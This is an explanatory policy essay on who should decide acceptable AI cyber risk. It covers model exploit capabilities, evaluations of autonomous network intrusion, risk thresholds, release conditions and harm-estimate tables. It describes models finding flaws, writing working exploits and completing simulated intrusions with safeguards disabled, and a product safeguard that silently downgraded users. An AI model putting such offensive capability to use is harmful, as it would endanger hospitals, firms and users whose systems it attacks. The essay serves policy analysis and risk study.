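# Who should set acceptable AI cyber risk: developers, security experts, governments and the public

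## The decisions involved and the terms they use

AI cyber capability is a model's ability to find flaws in software, write code that exploits them, or break into a computer network. This ability is dual-use, meaning that it serves both defence and attack. A software company can use a model to find and fix flaws in its own software, but a criminal can use the same model to find those flaws and break in. During 2026 the strongest models became so capable that releasing one could change how safe ordinary computer systems are. Somebody has to decide how much of that danger to accept in return for the repairs. Developers, security experts and governments have all claimed a say, and the public also has a claim because it would bear much of the harm.

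### One flaw, two uses

OpenBSD is a free operating system known mainly for its security. When one computer sends data to another over the internet, the receiver reports which pieces have arrived, so that the sender repeats only the missing ones. OpenBSD's programmers added this feature in 1998, but their code mistakenly checked only the end of a reported range of pieces, not the start. An attacker could supply a starting number so far out of range that the computer's arithmetic overflowed and the system treated the number as both too low and too high. The system would then delete the only entry in its list of missing pieces, try to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crash.

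Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, found this flaw in early 2026, 27 years after it entered the code. Anthropic's researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the successful run cost under $50, though it was one of a thousand runs that together cost nearly $20,000.

When a run like this succeeds, the model writes a bug report with steps that reproduce the flaw and a working demonstration of the attack. An OpenBSD maintainer, one of the programmers who look after the system, needs that report to find the mistake and check the fix. An attacker could use the same report to crash OpenBSD machines repeatedly, perhaps taking down a company's network. The maintainers have fixed this flaw, but a published fix also shows attackers where the mistake was, and each machine stays exposed until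 its owner installs the update. The harm therefore depends largely on who has a finding first and how quickly everyone else can repair their systems.

Carlini and colleagues attribute Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting software flaws to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic did not train the model specifically for this. They say the gains that help a model repair flaws also help it exploit them. A developer can train a model to refuse suspicious requests and can monitor customers, but it has no obvious way to give a model the ability to repair flaws without the ability to exploit them.

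### From April to December 2026

The question of who decides became urgent on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and declined to release it generally. The company instead gave access to roughly 50 organisations under a programme named Project Glasswing, as the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) recounts in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers were most worried by the model's ability to combine flaws into a complete attack. Elly Rostoum, a fellow at the think tank CEPA, wrote that Anthropic was in practice "behaving like a regulator". The White House, citing security risks, opposed the company's plan to admit more organisations. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, wanted vetted defenders to get such tools faster than attackers could adapt, and nobody had settled whose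 view should prevail.

Models have advanced considerably since then. On 1 December, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The institute had switched off the models' safeguards for the test. Thesis9 adds in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. These systems also still fail some tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved none of the hardest tier's challenges in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation from September.

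AI's ability to assist cyber attacks is distinct from the harm it causes. In late September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, but no comparable rise in attacks had yet appeared.

### Assessing a risk and accepting it

Risk assessment means estimating how likely and how large a harm is. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected harm from one type of attack as a product:

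E[H] = N × P × h

Here N is the number of attempts in a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the average harm from a success. As an invented example, suppose criminals attempt 10,000 intrusions into hospital networks a year, 1 in 100 succeeds, and each success costs $2 million. The expected harm is $200 million a year. A new model that raised the success rate to 1.2 in 100 would add $40 million, bringing the total to $240 million. Analysts may disagree about all of these numbers, but these are disagreements about facts, and incident records or better tests could in principle show whose estimates were closer.

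Risk acceptance means deciding that an estimated risk is worth bearing for the benefit it brings. No incident record can show whether quicker repairs to everyone's software justify $40 million of extra damage to hospitals. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) say that such a decision requires judging how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of reducing a risk should count, and how cautious to be when the estimates are poor. They point out that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model.

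Older industries show that reasonable limits on acceptable risk can differ widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a British safety commission that accepts a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people when firms transport dangerous substances. For tunnels and fixed installations, a Swiss federal office accepts only a one-in-100-billion yearly chance of an accident of that size. The activities and their benefits differ, but better accident data alone would not make the two limits agree.

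The question "Is this model safe enough?" combines an assessment of how safe the model is with a decision about whether to accept that level of safety. OpenAI combines them in *Path to Astra* (2026), its announcement about GPT-6 Astra, when it says it believes the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". An outside tester could check how often the safeguards fail, but skill at breaking software gives the tester no special authority to decide whether the remaining failures are few enough.

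The separation is useful but imperfect, because some value judgements enter the estimate itself. For example, the figure for worldwide cybercrime damage that Anterola and colleagues rely on reflects a choice to include what organisations spend on defence and leave out stolen intellectual property.

### Thresholds and release conditions

*Marginal risk* is the harm a model adds beyond what attackers could do without it. If criminals can find a flaw with a free scanning tool, a model that also finds it adds almost no risk. A model adds much more risk when it lets novices do specialists' work. For example, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for a way to take over a remote machine and had a working exploit by the next morning.

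The hard part is choosing the baseline. Koessler and colleagues ask whether "without it" should mean a world with no AI or a world that already contains competitors' models. Under the second baseline, each company could justify releasing something dangerous because its rivals will do the same. The choice matters more as capable models spread. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi, which anyone can download, did about as well on three simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, which succeeded Mythos Preview in June, while Anthropic was restricting access.

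A *risk threshold* is a stated level of expected harm above which a developer may not release a model as planned. For example, it might prohibit a release that would raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point. A *capability threshold* is a stated ability that triggers safeguards or review once a model shows it. One example is OpenAI's "Critical" level. In the company's plain-language version, a model reaches this level once it can discover new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without human direction. This level is part of OpenAI's *safety framework*, its published policy on dangerous capabilities and the measures they trigger.

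Companies mostly use capability thresholds because they can test an ability far more reliably than they can estimate harm. But an ability is only a proxy for risk, since it doesn't account for how many attackers will get the model or how well their targets can defend themselves. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), a review of company frameworks, found that their cyber thresholds generally lack explicit probabilities. Koessler and colleagues propose that companies first decide how much harm is too much, then work out which abilities would produce it and use those as their day-to-day thresholds.

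A *release condition* is the form in which a developer makes a model available: internal use, vetted users, a public service, or downloadable weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A developer can cut off a hacker who misuses a public service, but not one who has downloaded the weights. Anterola and colleagues therefore multiply expected harm by an exposure factor. They set it at 1 for a public service and below 1 for restricted access. It can exceed 1 for downloadable weights, because users can copy and retrain them and remove the safeguards. A *trusted partner* is an organisation that receives a restricted model before others, usually to fix flaws. The Linux Foundation, which supports a widely used free operating system, became one under Project Glasswing.

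### The decisions in order

A complete process for judging one model would contain six steps.

1. **Estimate harm and benefit.** Analysts work out how much damage the model would add and how much it would prevent by helping defenders repair flaws. This is risk assessment.
2. **Consult those affected.** Hospitals, software maintainers and ordinary users explain which losses they could absorb and which they could not. They may also know of harms that the analysts missed.
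3. **Set a threshold.** Somebody states how much expected harm is too much, or which ability will count as a warning. This is where risk acceptance becomes explicit.
4. **Test the model against it.** Testers find out whether the model crosses the line and whether its safeguards hold. The US government reviews some models early under Executive Order 14409 because of their cyber capability; a model it designates for this is a *covered frontier model*.
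5. **Choose who gets access.** The decision-maker picks a release condition and, if access is restricted, the trusted partners.
6. **Stop or recall.** If new evidence changes the estimate, somebody suspends the model or narrows access to it. One instrument is an *export control directive*, a US Commerce Department order that requires a licence before a named item reaches foreign nationals. The department used one in June 2026.

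The order of the third and fourth steps matters because a company that has already built a model and seen its test results has strong reasons to find the risk acceptable. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend setting the limit beforehand. Actual decisions have been less orderly. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic dropped the cyber category from its main safety framework in February 2026 without ever having set a threshold for it. Two months later, the company withheld Mythos Preview largely because of its cyber capability, with no published cyber threshold in that framework to compare the test results with.

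### Who could make them

Eight kinds of actor have some claim to take part. They differ in what they know and in what they can actually do.

| Candidate | What they know or control | How they could take part |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | The model, its test results and records of its use | Release, restrict or withdraw it |
| Security practitioners and researchers | How attacks and repairs work in practice | Test models and challenge estimates |
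| Security agencies | Intelligence about attackers | Warn, test and advise ministers |
| Civilian regulators | Powers to make rules and inspect companies | License models and enforce limits |
| Legislatures | The power to make law | Write thresholds and duties into statute |
| Courts | Evidence about particular disputes and harms | Award damages and review official orders |
| Infrastructure operators | Their own weak points and how long repairs take | Report dangers and install fixes |
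| The public | Which losses people would tolerate | Vote, answer consultations, join panels |

Some of these actors have already set limits on risk. Legislators in California and New York require developers to mitigate catastrophic risks, which Anterola and colleagues summarise as risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. Other actors would gain a role if the law changed. The R Street Institute, a US think tank, described two ways this could happen in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, written before the present generation of models. One is licensing, in which a government body would approve high-risk systems in advance. The other is liability, in which companies would be held responsible for harm after it occurred, through enforcement agencies and private lawsuits.

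No single group has all the relevant information. Koessler and colleagues write that companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence about attackers and society's weak points. They consider regulators the most legitimate actors to set risk thresholds, but a regulator would need both kinds of information to check a company's estimate. Security agencies are better placed to know about attackers and weak points, but they have interests of their own. CEPA notes that the US National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos while the White House was resisting wider access to it.

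## Arguments over who has the right to decide

Each group claims a say because of what it knows, controls or stands to lose. Such a claim can fail because the group lacks what it says it has, or because having it gives no right to decide. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) separates three meanings of being "responsible" for a risk: being able to reduce it, having a duty to reduce it, and being the one whose inaction lets the harm happen. A developer can reduce the risk from its own model, because it can switch the model off, but that ability does not settle whether it should also decide how much risk everyone else must live with.

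### Developers

The case for leaving the decision with developers rests on knowledge, control and speed. A company has usually tested its own model longer than anyone else. It also controls the service customers use to reach the model, so it can change a safeguard within hours. An outsider would have to learn about the model first, and attackers could use the delay.

Events in June support the point about speed. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with extra safeguards. One safeguard switched users to a weaker model, without telling them, if they seemed to be attempting *distillation*, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. Researchers objected, and by 11 June Anthropic had apologised and made the switch visible, as the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) recounts. Governments were slower. The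 White House issued its order on screening new models eight weeks after the Mythos announcement, and New York's law on frontier developers takes effect only in January 2027.

Developers' claim to know more is weaker, because they partly create that advantage themselves. Anthropic chose which organisations could use Mythos Preview, and outside researchers had to use public models, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute got access and ran its own tests. Others could gain similar knowledge if a rule required companies to give them access.

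The usual objection to letting developers decide is their profit motive. Abrahamsen and Aven (2012), in *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities*, examined a similar arrangement in Norwegian offshore oil, where regulations require each operator to set its own limits for major accident risk. Using expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under uncertainty, they concluded that limits set by an industry would not in general serve society. Koessler and colleagues apply the argument to AI, saying that regulators have better incentives than companies, particularly where a company's activity harms people outside it.

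Let H be the harm a release would cause, and let s be the share of that harm the company would pay for through lawsuits and lost customers. Let r be the company's profit from the release before those losses, and let B be the benefit to everyone, including the company.

The company gains from release if r > s × H

Society gains from release if B > H

In the earlier invented hospital example, a model adds $40 million of damage a year. Suppose the company would pay for 5 per cent of that, or $2 million. If the release earns the company $10 million and its total benefit is only $25 million, the company gains by going ahead, but society loses $15 million. The company can also be too cautious. If the model would bring $100 million of benefit but earn the company only $1 million, the company would do better to withhold it, and society would forgo a net gain of $60 million. The argument therefore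 shows that a profit-seeking company will tend to set the limit in the wrong place, but not that the limit will always be too lax.

A developer's motives can be hard to judge. The distillation safeguard served Anthropic's commercial interest by protecting its model from competitors who wanted to copy it. It also had a safety rationale, since copying can pass dangerous abilities to companies with weaker safeguards. An outsider can't tell which reason prevailed. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI*, found even the decision to withhold Mythos suspect. A company that announces its product is too dangerous to sell also advertises how good the product is.

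Even a company with good motives has to choose criteria for who gets the model first, and these soon become political. A company that wants to help democracies protect themselves must decide which states count as democracies, what to do about an ally whose elections are becoming less free, and whom to supply when two groups both claim to be the government. Under a narrower rule, such as supplying only credible defenders, people can still disagree about whom to put first. An American company may think first of the firms that run infrastructure for its American customers, while a citizen of a smaller country may think first of their national cybersecurity agency. Technical knowledge can't settle which of them is right, and nobody outside the company chose the people who will decide.

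OpenAI wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It prefers to check identities and apply objective criteria, which probably removes some favouritism, but OpenAI still writes the criteria. In April it was expanding its access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but it kept its most permissive cyber model of the time for vetted security firms, organisations and researchers.

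In November 2025, an interviewer asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had elected him and OpenAI's Sam Altman. "No one. Honestly, no one," he replied, adding that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies making these decisions (Fortune, 2025). *After Mythos*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, commends Anthropic's restraint but finds little that would compel another developer to show the same. It points to GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released after rating the model's cyber risk "high". Critics argued that the company had left out safeguards that its own framework required at that level.

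### Security experts

Security practitioners know how intruders get into real networks and how long organisations take to repair them. People without that experience can mistake an alarming demonstration for a large change in risk. Saxe, who has had a long career in the field, makes this argument in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*. He has attended AI policy meetings since 2022 and describes think-tank staff, safety researchers from AI companies and famous machine-learning scientists, most of whom had never defended or attacked a network. He wants far more practitioners to take part in these meetings, without excluding the people who already do.

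Practitioners would improve the estimates, but they disagree even about basic facts. Schneier wrote in June that a British group had found a public OpenAI model to be as powerful as Mythos. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, from November, cites independent evaluations in which Mythos Preview was substantially better at cyber tasks than any rival released during the study. The choice of test explains part of this conflict. In one simulated attack, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. Ten attempts are far too few to tell the two models apart. The policy writer Dean Ball, in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, thought Mythos was still ahead in open-ended searches for new flaws, which is a different skill.

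Experts also draw opposite conclusions from facts they agree on. Saxe reports that testers his employers hired to break into their networks succeeded alarmingly often, long before modern AI. He infers that attackers were never short of flaws, so a model that finds more of them changes little. If a shortage of flaws had been holding attackers back, he says, breaches would already have surged. Ball similarly observes that most attackers trick people instead of exploiting unknown flaws. But he thinks they do so because finding flaws has been slow and expensive, and that they will do both once AI makes finding flaws cheap. No matching rise in attacks had appeared by late September, which favours Saxe so far but doesn't refute Ball, since criminals may need time to change their habits.

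Many experts have commercial interests too. Several people who run security companies signed the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, which asked Washington to lift its June restrictions on Anthropic's models. A security company can lose business when its staff lose access to the best model. However, the letter also asked that any regulation come from a democratic rule-making process. Security companies' expertise is still useful, but their commercial interest is a reason to ask for evidence that others can check.

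Even a unanimous and disinterested panel would face the objection that experts have no right to decide which risks a democracy accepts. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, trace this objection to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found modern risk analysis. Starr held that technologists in a democracy should only quantify a risk, and he regarded experts who also decide whether to accept it as a mark of an autocratic society. Khlaaf and Myers West, who work at the AI Now Institute, argue that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over these decisions while legislatures and regulators have failed to set limits. Their paper is mainly about military AI, but the argument does not depend on the military setting.

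A number can't settle what risk is acceptable, because the analyst who picks the formula behind it has already made part of the public's decision. In one of Starr's examples, a way of valuing harm makes disabling one person for a year worse than disabling 365 people for a day each, although both add up to 365 lost days. The cyber equivalent would be one hospital losing its computers for a year and 365 hospitals losing theirs for a day. A formula that adds up the lost days treats the two as equal, but most people probably would not.

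Starr didn't keep strictly to his own rule, since he also recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, though others were free to reject it. Saxe's essay similarly mixes technical assessment with a judgment about what is worthwhile. Practitioners are well placed to assess his claim that defenders have gained more than attackers. But he also says that restrictions would burden start-ups and independent researchers too much to be worthwhile, and a hospital manager with no security training has as much standing as he does to decide that.

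### Governments

Elected governments have the authority to bind everyone, which companies and experts lack. *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, an April essay on the law and policy site Just Security, builds its case on that authority. It argues that a democratic society shouldn't have to rely on the self-restraint of company leaders when a single release decision can endanger banks, power grids and hospitals. Regulators should therefore be able to test a model before release and pause it if the risk is unacceptable, a power the essay compares to a bank stress test. They would step in only when a company wanted to make a model widely available, and would leave training and research alone.

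The essay also argued that no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing Mythos. But in June the US government used export controls to force both Mythos and Fable offline. It had the power to intervene, but no published standard for when it would do so. Ball had made a similar complaint in May, after the White House turned down Anthropic's request to give Mythos to more organisations. He wrote that officials had followed no formal process and relied on no particular legal authority. Even in an elected government, officials need a law or rule that sets out what they may order.

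Governments also claim to know things they can't publish. If intelligence agencies have seen foreign hackers preparing to use a model, officials can hardly explain this without warning the hackers. *Transformer*'s writer partly accepts this argument and says he is inclined to believe the people who saw the secret briefings about Mythos. He still opposed the shutdown, because similar capabilities were becoming available elsewhere and an export control can't reach those. Secret evidence may show that a model is dangerous, but a ban's effect on safety also depends on what rival models can do, which outsiders can test.

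Ball's main objection is that a government regulator with sole power over releases would have a reason to keep strong models from the public. Software companies want to find and repair flaws in their products, but governments sometimes keep the flaws they find secret so that their spies can use them to break into foreign computers. Mythos could hinder this spying by helping a company such as Microsoft find and fix a flaw that American spies were using. Ball calls governments the only wholly legitimate actors with a reason to want the world's software less secure. The US government has a formal process for deciding which flaws to disclose, but it runs that process itself.

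This objection applies to some parts of government much more than others. When Microsoft repairs a flaw, a spy agency loses a possible way into its targets' computers, while a health ministry only benefits. Readers who replied to Ball made the related point that the law can protect a public body from the executive, and that some public bodies are more independent of a president than some nominally private ones. Another reader thought the most dangerous future capabilities would have to belong to the state alone. Ball prefers private verifiers under public oversight, and discloses his affiliation with a non-profit that works on legislation to create them.

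Political interference is a more immediate danger. The Stimson Center points out that the White House tightened its control over frontier models soon after a public clash with Anthropic over military use of the company's models. Officials may have acted purely on security grounds, but if they can block releases, they can also use that power to punish a company that has displeased them. Such quarrels can also weaken the agencies that test models. Ball reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main testing body for AI, had a budget of under $10 million and that the White House had dismissed its new director for having come from Anthropic. The agency thus lost someone who might have understood the model it most needed to assess.

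A national government also has no mandate from people in other countries. The June order applied to all foreign nationals, who cannot vote in American elections. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes how allied governments saw that Washington could cut off their access instantly. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) raises a wider concern that the United States and China control most of the strongest models. It mentions an international committee modelled on the UN's nuclear watchdog as a possible remedy, but considers one unlikely while governments are competing with each other.

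### The people who would bear the harm

One moral argument is that the people at risk should have a say. *The Right to AI* (2025) starts from the premise, taken from democratic theory, that decisions affecting the public should include input from those affected. A cyberattack can close a hospital or empty a bank account, so a decision to release a model that makes attacks easier, or to withhold one that could have prevented them, affects the public.

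Saeri and colleagues provide some evidence that the people most exposed to AI risks are not the ones who control them. In late 2025 they questioned 272 AI experts over three rounds, showing them one another's reasoning between rounds. The panel judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to AI risks, and gave developers and governing bodies the most responsibility for dealing with those risks. The researchers call this a form of moral hazard, meaning that the people who take the risk are not the ones who suffer if it goes wrong. These are experts' opinions about the public, and the study did not survey the public itself.

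The gap is widest for people outside the countries that build the models. Gorsky (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity*, notes that no African government, telecoms operator or university was among the early members of Project Glasswing. African countries lead the world in mobile money, which handles about $1.4 trillion a year and already attracts AI-assisted fraud. Yet fewer than 300,000 security professionals protect the continent's digital economy. A private American company decided who would get the defensive tool first, and no African parliament could change that decision. Attackers would get comparable models within months.

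*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) examines the related question of who should choose the values that developers build into a model. Some philosophers say that only a democratic choice could be legitimate, because the model's rules coerce people. According to the paper, they would have to prove four things: that the rules do coerce people, that the coercion is unjustified, that a democratic procedure could justify it, and that rule by experts could not prevent it.

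For cyber risk, the first step seems fairly easy to defend when applied to restrictions, since these stop people from using a tool they want. It is less clearly true of releases, which expose people to the danger of attack but don't order them to do anything. The last two steps are much harder to defend. A vote in the United States can hardly justify imposing a danger on Kenya. Expert regulators may also be legitimate enough without a direct vote on the model if an elected legislature appoints them and can dismiss them. The argument therefore supports public control over the people who decide, but perhaps not more direct control.

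The people at risk cannot each have a veto. A hospital that fears new attacks could block a model's release, while a software maintainer who needs the model to find flaws could block a decision to withhold it. People can reasonably claim a share in making the rule instead.

People can say whether they would accept a slightly higher chance of a week without hospital records in return for safer phones, even if they can't explain how an attacker combines three small flaws to take control of a machine. Few could explain that, which is why the standard objection to letting the public decide is that ordinary people know too little. They do need an honest estimate of how likely each outcome is, and whoever supplies it can sway their answer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions proposals to gather public views through panels that bring several affected groups together. Such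 panels would at least let people question the estimates.

### Whether anyone should hold the gate

Some writers think restricting access to models is itself dangerous, whoever does it. The Stimson Center argues that restrictions gain only a little time, citing researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that downloadable models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months. The gap may now be six months or less, since the downloadable Kimi model roughly matched Mythos 5 in the British tests within about six months of Mythos 5's June release. The Stimson Center also says that restrictions divert money and attention from repairs. While Washington was tightening control over models, the administration proposed cutting $700 million from its own cybersecurity agency.

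Restricting access to AI creates power that may outlast the danger that justified the restriction. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, compares AI with railways and electricity, which changed who could take part in the economy. Training a leading model now costs billions of dollars, so universities already struggle to work at the frontier, and companies that control access can decide which research is permissible. His example is Anthropic's hidden distillation safeguard. He thinks the company's real mistake was assuming it had the right to make that decision, and that withdrawing the safeguard did not correct this. He also argues that aviation and medicine became safer because many people could find and challenge mistakes, and that a handful of secretive companies will miss more of them.

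*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) lists ways in which controls built into computer chips can come to be misused. Officials or companies could use them to watch legitimate researchers, hold back commercial rivals or deny computing power to political opponents, even if nobody planned this when the controls were introduced. The list also applies to other kinds of restrictions.

None of these writers defends openness in every case. The Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos because it was the first model of its kind. Konwinski wants a well-funded research commons where scientists from many institutions could use the best models. Schneier wants governments to fund open models as a public alternative to the companies' models. These proposals would change who controls access and might give it to more people, but somebody would still have to decide who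 could join the commons and what the public models could do.

The main reply is that open release also imposes a choice on other people, since a company that publishes a model's weights decides on behalf of every hospital and bank that attackers may have them too. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) adds that safety tests done before release lose their value because they can't cover the altered versions users later make. The company also can't take back published weights, whereas it can lift a restriction that turns out to be pointless. This is a good reason for caution about the first release of a new capability, but a much weaker one once an equally capable model is free to download.

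Restrictions can do permanent harm too. If a small hospital can't use a model that would have found a weakness in its systems, and criminals steal its patients' records, later access won't make those records private again. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* acknowledges that its proposal to have public institutions assign different levels of access would concentrate capability in fewer hands. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe, and that much depends on whether people can contest decisions and hold those in charge to account. That seems right, because somebody decides under every arrangement, even when a company simply publishes the weights. It is therefore more useful to compare who might decide and what limits they would face.

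### Five tests for a decision-maker

The arguments above suggest five tests for whether a person or body has the right to make a particular decision. The tests apply to each decision separately, because a body that is fit to evaluate a model may not be fit to choose who gets access to it.

| Test | Question to ask | A sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Can the decision-maker obtain and understand the evidence that this decision needs? | It has to accept the developer's figures because it can't repeat the tests |
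| Mandate | Does a law or other public rule give it this power over the people affected? | It can't name the rule, or the harm falls mainly on people outside its authority |
| Independence | Would it decide the same way if it had no money, influence or intelligence to gain? | The choice that suits its own interests keeps winning without published reasons |
| Speed | Can it act before attackers exploit the danger or copies of the model spread? | Its procedure takes longer than rivals need to catch up |
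| Accountability | Must it give reasons, and can someone overturn the decision or remove the people who made it? | Those harmed by a mistake have nobody to appeal to |

A mandate gives someone the power to decide but does not make them accountable for how they use it. A minister may have clear legal authority to block a model and still give no reasons that a court or parliament could examine. To guard against this, *The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests powers that expire unless lawmakers renew them, and seats for civil society groups that can inspect the records and challenge decisions before an independent body.

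The tests can also conflict. If a president can dismiss the head of a testing agency at will, voters have some control over the agency through the president, but its staff may hesitate to report an unwelcome result. Giving the head a fixed term would protect the staff but weaken that control. Public consultation strengthens a mandate but takes months. That delay is tolerable when a regulator is setting a threshold for future models, but could be disastrous when criminals are already using a model to break into hospitals. In an emergency, a company or agency may have to act first and justify its decision to an independent reviewer within days.

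## Estimating the harm and the benefit

Security experts can supply some of the evidence needed to set acceptable risk much more reliably than the rest. They can show that a flaw is real by reproducing it, and that an attack works by running it against a copy of the software. They can put a model in a simulated company network and record how far it gets. But no experiment can show how many criminals will use a model after its release, or how much they will steal with it. Experts have to estimate those numbers, and their estimates differ widely.

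### What the tests show

Anterola and colleagues draw their evidence about models mainly from one simulated intrusion, which the UK's AI Security Institute has used to test successive models. The simulation has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control of a company's network. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, managed fewer than two steps on average. Claude Opus 4.5 managed 11 in late 2025 and Opus 4.6 managed 16 in February 2026, but neither finished. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April, completed all 32 steps in 2 of 10 runs. Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 runs at first and in 6 of 10 in a later evaluation.

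Even with the later score, ten runs don't clearly separate the two models. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate is about 3 to 56 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 26 to 88 per cent for Mythos Preview, so the two ranges overlap.

The scores also depend on how much work the testers let a model do, measured in *tokens*, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. A model that scores zero may have run out of tokens. But nobody was defending the simulated network, so a real intrusion would be harder.

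Mythos Preview also outperformed GPT-5.5 on two other tests, but by less than its lead of about 200 per cent on the previous test. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* cites a US government test of writing working exploits, on which Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7, a lead of about 40 per cent. In an academic test with 898 real flaws, Mythos Preview exploited 157 and GPT-5.5 exploited 120, a lead of about 30 per cent.

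Newer models have surpassed all of these results. Two of them, both from OpenAI, beat the institute's well-defended network in every completed run. Once several models succeed every time, a test can't show which of them is most dangerous.

### From a test score to a harm estimate

To turn a score into an amount of harm, analysts first list the ways in which attackers might use a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this threat modelling and says several developers already do it. Anterola and colleagues then apply their formula N × P × h (attempts, chance of success and harm per success) to each type of attack, once for a world with AI and once for a world without it, and subtract:

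Added harm from one type of attack = (N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

The numbers marked 1 describe the world with AI and those marked 0 the world without it. Adding up the results for all types of attack gives the harm from a fully public service. The last step is to multiply by an exposure factor, s, for the release condition:

Added harm under a release condition = s × (sum over all types of attack)

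The formula is little more than bookkeeping, and people who disagree about AI could all accept it. The disagreements start with the numbers.

The baseline for the world without AI is an estimate in *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, a summary by the research organisation GovAI, which published the estimate, attributes about $200 billion to individuals' losses, another $200 billion to businesses' losses and $100 billion to extra spending on defence. The researchers estimated the losses by scaling up surveys of British businesses and American individuals to the whole world. Surveys include losses that victims never report to the police. The FBI received complaints about only $16.6 billion of losses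 in 2024.

Including defence spending is a value judgement, and leaving it out would lower the baseline to $400 billion. Measuring harm in dollars is also a value judgement. It excludes delayed operations and deaths unless someone assigns them a dollar value, and it treats a $10,000 loss the same whether a bank or a family loses the money.

The authors divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack and estimate how much a public model as capable as Mythos Preview would add to each. The table combines the last four types, which need the most skill.

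| Type of attack | Attempts a year without AI | Extra attempts with AI | Chance that an extra attempt succeeds | Harm per success | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for passwords | 80 million | 20% | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Common malicious software | 20 million | 15% | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | 15% | 20% | $250,000 | $15.0 billion |
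| Ransomware against small firms | 500,000 | 10% | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware against large firms | 50,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $12.0 billion |
| Data theft from large firms | 25,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $6.0 billion |
| Four kinds of elite attack | 3,272 | 2–5% | 1% or less | $50 million to $10 billion | $0.25 billion |
| **Total** | | | | | **$67.9 billion** |

In phishing, criminals trick people into giving up their passwords. The paper assumes that AI would add 20 per cent to the existing 80 million attempts. If 12 per cent of those 16 million extra attempts succeed and each success costs $10,000, the added harm is $19.2 billion. In ransomware attacks, criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The 60 per cent success rate for attacks on large firms comes from Mythos Preview's score of 6 out of 10 on the simulated intrusion.

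The table simplifies the formula by counting only the extra attempts. It assumes that AI doesn't help the criminals behind the 80 million phishing attempts that would happen anyway. If their success rate also rose, from 10 to 12 per cent, the phishing row would come to $35.2 billion.

The authors then apply the exposure factors:

| Release condition | Exposure factor | Added harm if the baseline is $100 billion | If it is $500 billion | If it is $1 trillion |
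|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Public service | 1 | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
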